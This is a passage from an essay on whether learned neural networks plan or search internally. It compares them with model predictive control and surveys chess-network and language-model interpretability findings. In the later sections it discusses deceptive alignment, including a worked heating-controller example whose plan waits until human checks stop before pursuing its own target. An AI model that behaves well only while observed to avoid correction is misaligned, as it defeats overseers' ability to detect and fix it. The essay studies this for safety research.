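Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer look-ahead and to alternative lines of play. Cruz found look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal there was weak. Cruz also found 609 puzzles in which the network gave two lines of play about equal probability. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. We would expect this if the two lines compete and their later moves affect the outcome. Cruz cautions that the results can't settle whether this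 is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Theoretical work suggests how the number of layers could limit such look-ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer, the same general type of network as the chess network, that searches a graph and can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps with k layers. That is 5 steps for 5 layers and 33 for 8. The same formula would give 4,097 steps for the chess network's 15 layers, so its limit near seven moves probably has another cause, such as what was useful in training. Looking ahead is also much harder in chess than in a graph whose connections are given.

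*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced how a Leela network arrives at different candidate moves and found that the computations run largely in parallel. This is consistent with a network that builds up support for each move separately and then picks the move with the most support. Such a network would compare options, but unlike a tree search, it would not use the result for one move to decide which to examine next.

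In the position Lin and colleagues studied most closely, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to features that put too much weight on defending against threats around one of White's own pawns.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that such failures are common. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer has the right move but the final output is wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described is present in these puzzles too, but the last layers shift towards safer moves and override it. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither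 captures nor gives check. Pushing the activations away from features such as king safety recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

A separate part of the same network estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays, which means the network contains the information it needs to choose correctly. The training target would also have put nearly all its weight on the correct move, so a strange training objective doesn't explain the mistakes.

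An MPC controller acts directly on the result of its search, while in the chess network look-ahead is one of several influences on the move. A researcher who found the look-ahead and treated it as the whole decision would predict the wrong move in thousands of positions.

### Future words in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can represent text it has not yet written without using that representation, or use it without first comparing it with anything else.

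Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tested only for a representation of upcoming text. They took the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at a break between paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them. The reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as text the model wrote when given only that paragraph's first five tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, almost no information about the next paragraph's topic was available before the break. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of such information, a standard that Hanna and Ameisen reject.

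In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked 14 open models to complete rhyming couplets. In the larger models, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme that would end the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. For comparison, they did the same at the last word of the first line.

| Model | Switched rhyme after a change at the last word | Switched rhyme after a change at the line break |
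| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used what it had stored at the line break. The other models relied instead on the word they had to rhyme with, even where the probe worked well. The percentages are rough because the test used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and the rest is too large for that to matter much.

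*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case of a language model planning a rhyme, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the activations at the end of that line already represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally wrote a line about a starving rabbit. When Lindsey's team suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

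In MPC terms, the chosen rhyme works like a terminal constraint, since the line has to end on it and the earlier words have to lead up to it. The model also had two candidate words, which makes this case closer to a search than the others. But that doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each word and kept the better one. It may have chosen one because that word was more strongly associated with carrots.

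Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, which also produced a rhyme ending in "habit". The activations for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned. When it had to arrange digits into the largest possible number, it represented the word "sort", which it would use later, before it began writing the code. When they suppressed that representation, the model started on a different program, which failed. The model switched between planning and improvising even from one token to the next.

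Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test requires that a model's representation of a later word both cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and shape the words before it (backward planning). Their simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model must select the noun before it can choose "an" over "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined internally, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

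Looking one word ahead in this way is planning over a very short distance. In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models carried the required rhyme forward, and changing it changed the ending about 40% of the time. The words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning. They found some in short stories when they pushed the models towards particular words, and the larger models more often built a fitting phrase such as "in the night".

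The evidence for forward planning in language models is good, but the evidence for backward planning is patchy, and no one has yet shown a model comparing worked-out alternatives. The open models in these experiments have at most 70 billion parameters, though, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size.

Training may matter as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen note that in ordinary pretraining the model always receives the correct previous words, even if it would have written "a" where the sentence needed "an", so its failures to plan ahead never affect the text it has to continue. In reinforcement learning on text the model wrote itself, those mistakes remain in the text, so this kind of training may favor planning more strongly.

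*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found no clear sign of internal search in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The model played tic-tac-toe and wrote out its reasoning, including plans several moves deep. It often chose the best move while misdescribing the board. It once reported two O's and one empty square when the board had one O and six empty squares. The simplest explanation is that the written plan had little to do with the choice of move. Tic-tac-toe is also small enough to play perfectly from memorized patterns, so a model can play it well without learning to search.

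## Where the comparison with learned systems breaks down

The Sokoban network seems to search, but nobody has found a separate objective in it. An MPC program is easier to understand because engineers keep its cost function, model and solver separate so that they can write and test each one. Gradient descent selects only for performance, and a network that mixes these parts together might perform just as well.

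### Separate parts or a mixture

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that researchers should not expect to find a distinct optimizer inside the networks now in common use. A transformer passes information once through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, while an MPC solver applies the same model repeatedly. LeWorldModel's full search runs 30 rounds and predicts five steps in each, so it uses its model 150 times in sequence. The Leela chess network has 15 layers and would need many more, each with its own copy of the model, to run a search like this in one pass. The post therefore expects these networks to contain a stack of heuristics that borrow pieces of search procedures.

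*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes a similar case. Gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation, and search uses computation and memory inefficiently. Gradient descent also doesn't strongly favor short programs, though people often expect training to find search because search programs are short.

An opposing argument, described in the section on the objective, is that a search able to handle many goals has to take its target as an input. NicholasKees and janus also give a reason why training might favor separate parts. Gradient descent can change a separate part as long as it still fits the others, whereas most changes to the weights break something when everything in a network depends on everything else. But they share some of the doubts about transformers, because a search that evaluates options at several stages would have to learn the evaluation again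 for each stage.

A simple model from Hubinger and colleagues helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose training has a total amount P of optimization to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend all of it on tuned rules, or spend f(x) on producing an algorithm that does an amount x of optimization by itself in every situation. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

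Suppose P is 1,000 and a search algorithm with x = 10 uses up 500 of it, so f(x) = 500. If the number of situations, N, is 10, the search algorithm gives 50 + 10 = 60 per situation, while rules alone give 100. If N is 100, search gives 5 + 10 = 15 and rules alone give 10. Search is better when N is greater than f(x)/x, which is 50 here. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. In the model's terms, skeptics think f(x) is very high for a transformer, while the other side thinks N is high enough to make up for it.

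The two views lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find:

| Test | If optimization is spread out | If the search has a separate target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask one network for moves in chess and in Go | Mostly different circuits handle the two games | The same circuit searches in both, with different targets |
| Overwrite the activations that seem to encode the goal | Behavior changes in some situations and breaks down in others | The network competently pursues the new goal, even in unfamiliar situations |
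| Look for a pattern already known from another network | The pattern rarely carries over | A similar division into target and search turns up again |

The evidence so far is mixed. The Sokoban network repeats one procedure many times, but it is recurrent, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says its arguments would need rethinking for recurrent networks. The Sokoban network's aim is also built into its weights rather than given as an input.

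The chess network isn't recurrent, and it mixes look-ahead with a preference for safe moves, much as the post would predict. Parts of this mixture are surprisingly easy to locate, though. Sandmann and colleagues examined an attention head, a component that controls how much information flows between each pair of squares. One of its 4,096 settings carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. In 61.6% of the puzzles where the network finds the answer and then discards it, removing this setting had a larger effect than removing all the others together. In another test, they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats with a single adjustment to a late layer. Out of 10,000 puzzles, the network then solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. This looks more like a separable preference than a set of unrelated rules,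 although it concerns caution and not the goal of the game.

A cleaner test would use the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A standard method solves it by repeating one simple step. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that trained networks won't discover this method. One reader commented that a network with enough layers would probably discover it, and the reply was that this would be a reason to reconsider.

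The limit on layers also matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the same layers process each new token. The number of layers limits only a search within one pass through the network, which Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes from a search that spans many passes and stores intermediate results in the text.

### What a refinery controller can't plan

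Even an obvious search may be harmless. A program that searches for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)² fits the 2019 definition, but it only produces a square root of 2. An MPC controller, by contrast, chooses actions for their predicted effects on the plant. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world.

An MPC controller can compare plans only by the effects that its model predicts. Presumably none of the variables in Cutler's ammonia plant controller described the operator who could switch it off. A controller without such variables can't prefer a plan because the plan would deceive or obstruct the operator. It can still cause accidents, because its cost function doesn't penalize effects that the model leaves out, such as the release of a gas.

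Millidge warns that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave arbitrarily differently from how it behaved in the past. The warning applies to systems with much broader models than a refinery controller's. With a linear model and a squared cost, the controller's solver already finds the exact minimum, so more computation would change nothing.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

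1. The system's objective extends across parameter updates.
2. The system can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular base objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

A refinery controller normally meets none of these conditions. The closest thing to a parameter update is an engineer retuning the cost function, and the controller's plans usually end long before the next retuning. A cost function summed over an infinite future arguably meets the first condition, since it formally includes the time after retuning. The second condition would still fail because the controller's model predicts things like temperatures and flows, not the engineer's changes to the cost function. The third fails as well, because a controller that can't predict retuning also can't predict that it will stop.

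A controller could meet all three without a new kind of solver. Suppose a heating controller has a daily cost of (T − 25)², where T is the temperature in °C, but the household wants 20°C. Someone checks the temperature on the first two days and permanently resets the target to 20 if the room is at any other temperature. After that, nobody checks. If the controller's model leaves this person out, the best plan is to heat the room to 25 immediately. If the model includes the person, a ten-day plan looks different:

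| Plan | Predicted temperatures | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat to 25 at once | 25 for one day, then 20 for nine | 9 × 25 = 225 |
| Wait until the checks stop | 20 for two days, then 25 for eight | 2 × 25 = 50 |

The solver's ordinary minimization produces a plan that waits. The engineer changed only the model, not the cost formula or the solver. As with the agent that preferred corner B, waiting is better only if the plan covers at least four days.

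An engineer is unlikely to write such a model by accident, but training might produce one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that each small piece of information about the base objective could improve a network's score, so training could add this information gradually. A network could also learn about its situation from its inputs, as a system that forecasts technology stocks might if it received data about current AI methods. The third condition depends on what the system expects, so a system that wrongly expected oversight to end could also be deceptive.

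The danger depends heavily on what the model covers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a hypothetical AI that simulates how large numbers of people would react to a political event, then picks the actions with the best simulated result. Such an AI would use the basic MPC method with a vastly larger model.

### Powerful systems that don't search

The 2019 definition may also leave out systems that are dangerous without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats. Plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, but no part of a plant appears to represent a target. Demski suggests that a trained system like this could be severely misaligned without explicitly planning a betrayal. He cautions that nobody understands learned optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

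Hubinger and colleagues draw a different lesson from plants. Evolution's selection pressure is spread over a huge range of situations, so the rules it tunes directly must stay simple. Animals that can work out what to do in a new situation have a large advantage.

The toy model suggests that this advantage may shrink with enough training. If P is 100,000 instead of 1,000 and there are 100 situations, rules alone give 1,000 per situation, and the searching algorithm gives only slightly more, 995 + 10 = 1,005.

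Systems without a built-in search can be strong. According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a strength rating of 3,055 without its tree search, higher than the best human players, although its network might look ahead internally. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* found that MPC with learned models could improve performance and data efficiency on difficult movement tasks, but that well-tuned agents without planning were strong competitors, even when they had to control many joints.

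A researcher who looked only for a plan, a model and a cost function could miss learned systems that pursue goals without explicit search. The alternative is to identify goals from behavior, whether or not the system searches, but it is unclear how objective this can be.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a researcher's formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

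One measure they criticize is how well we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it is optimizing some goal. If a mouse in a maze keeps heading for the cheese, we can predict its choices by assuming that its goal is cheese, but the goal could also be this particular piece, any food, or cheese only when the mouse can eat it immediately. The researcher has to decide how finely to distinguish goals before measuring anything.

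Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They use it to argue that an agent's goal need not lie entirely inside the agent. Hubinger and colleagues would probably call this mouse pseudo-aligned, like the red-door agent. A yellow object that isn't cheese would show the difference between looking for cheese and looking for something yellow.

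Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to agency in general. They argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary and what we accept as a goal, among other choices. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. With MPC, we could draw the boundary around the controller alone or include the engineer who retunes it. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

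MPC provides a partial reply, because an engineer can read the cost function and change it. In the earlier example, when the engineer changed the target from 0 to 3, the plant settled at 3, regardless of what an observer chooses to call an agent. This shows that part of the program works as an objective, but not that there is only one correct way to describe that objective. Different cost functions can produce the same actions, and a tuned cost function can be misleading when read alone. Rajcic and Søgaard could also reply that "cost function" is itself a description chosen by an observer. But we can predict the effects of an edit better with some descriptions than with others, which is a reason to prefer them.

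This reply is harder to apply to trained networks. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only limited evidence that goals can't be found inside networks, because very different weights can carry out the same computation. The successful probes of the Sokoban networks used activations rather than weights.

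*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behavior and the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moves through grids one step at a time towards a goal square. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. We can't determine from behavior alone whether the key was a second goal or whether the model wrongly predicted that it would need the key.

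In MPC, an engineer could check whether the cost function rewarded picking up the key. Arghal and colleagues instead trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look wrong on the real grid may make sense on the model's map. The activations contained more of the layout and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when they mostly encoded the next action.

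### Building the search in on purpose

Some alignment researchers have proposed building a hand-written search into AI systems because it is easier to inspect than a learned one. This reduces the need for a learned search only if the built-in one is competitive. Otherwise, developers may leave it out, or training may still favor a learned search.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a system that combines a hand-written search with a network trained to predict the base objective. Training then rewards accurate predictions, even when an inaccurate prediction would happen to produce good actions. The tuned controller from the section on the objective shows why this could help, since its terminal weight worked well only because its model was wrong. But the approach doesn't solve the red-door problem, because a network could predict the reward perfectly in the training mazes without distinguishing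 doors from red things.

Engineers already build MPC into trained systems. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) describes policies that contain an MPC solver, and gives a way to calculate how small changes in the cost or model affect the solver's actions, so that gradient descent can train both. For example, the one-step controller with the correct model has a first action of −2Px/(1 + P). Raising P from 1.835 to 1.935 changes the action at x = 1 from about −1.29 to about −1.32.

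These policies needed much less data than a generic neural network. But if developers train such a policy only on its final actions, errors in its cost function and model can again compensate for each other.

Speed has also been an obstacle. Adabag, Greiff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentiable Model Predictive Control on the GPU* that traditional solvers calculate in sequence, which makes poor use of the parallel chips that run neural networks. They built a solver that uses those chips better.

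A built-in search may not prevent a trained component from learning another one. Leela Chess Zero's hand-written tree search probably even made its network more likely to learn the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found, because looking ahead should help the network predict which moves the tree search will examine.

The tree search can correct some of the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full program on puzzles where the network finds the right move and then discards it. With enough search, the program recovered the solutions, but it needed more search than when the proposals came from the network's second-to-last layer. The network's preference for safe moves delayed the tree search by directing it to other moves first, which a reader couldn't learn from the search code alone.

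Leela's learned look-ahead doesn't seem to have a different goal from the tree search, so it isn't an example of a hidden optimizer with a conflicting objective. But it shows that a readable search can depend on a trained component that is much harder to read. Developers can measure this dependence by replacing the trained component's proposals with a plain starting guess. The gradient solver that Spieler and colleagues tested never completed the block-stacking task from such a guess, so reading its code would explain very little about how the robot succeeds.
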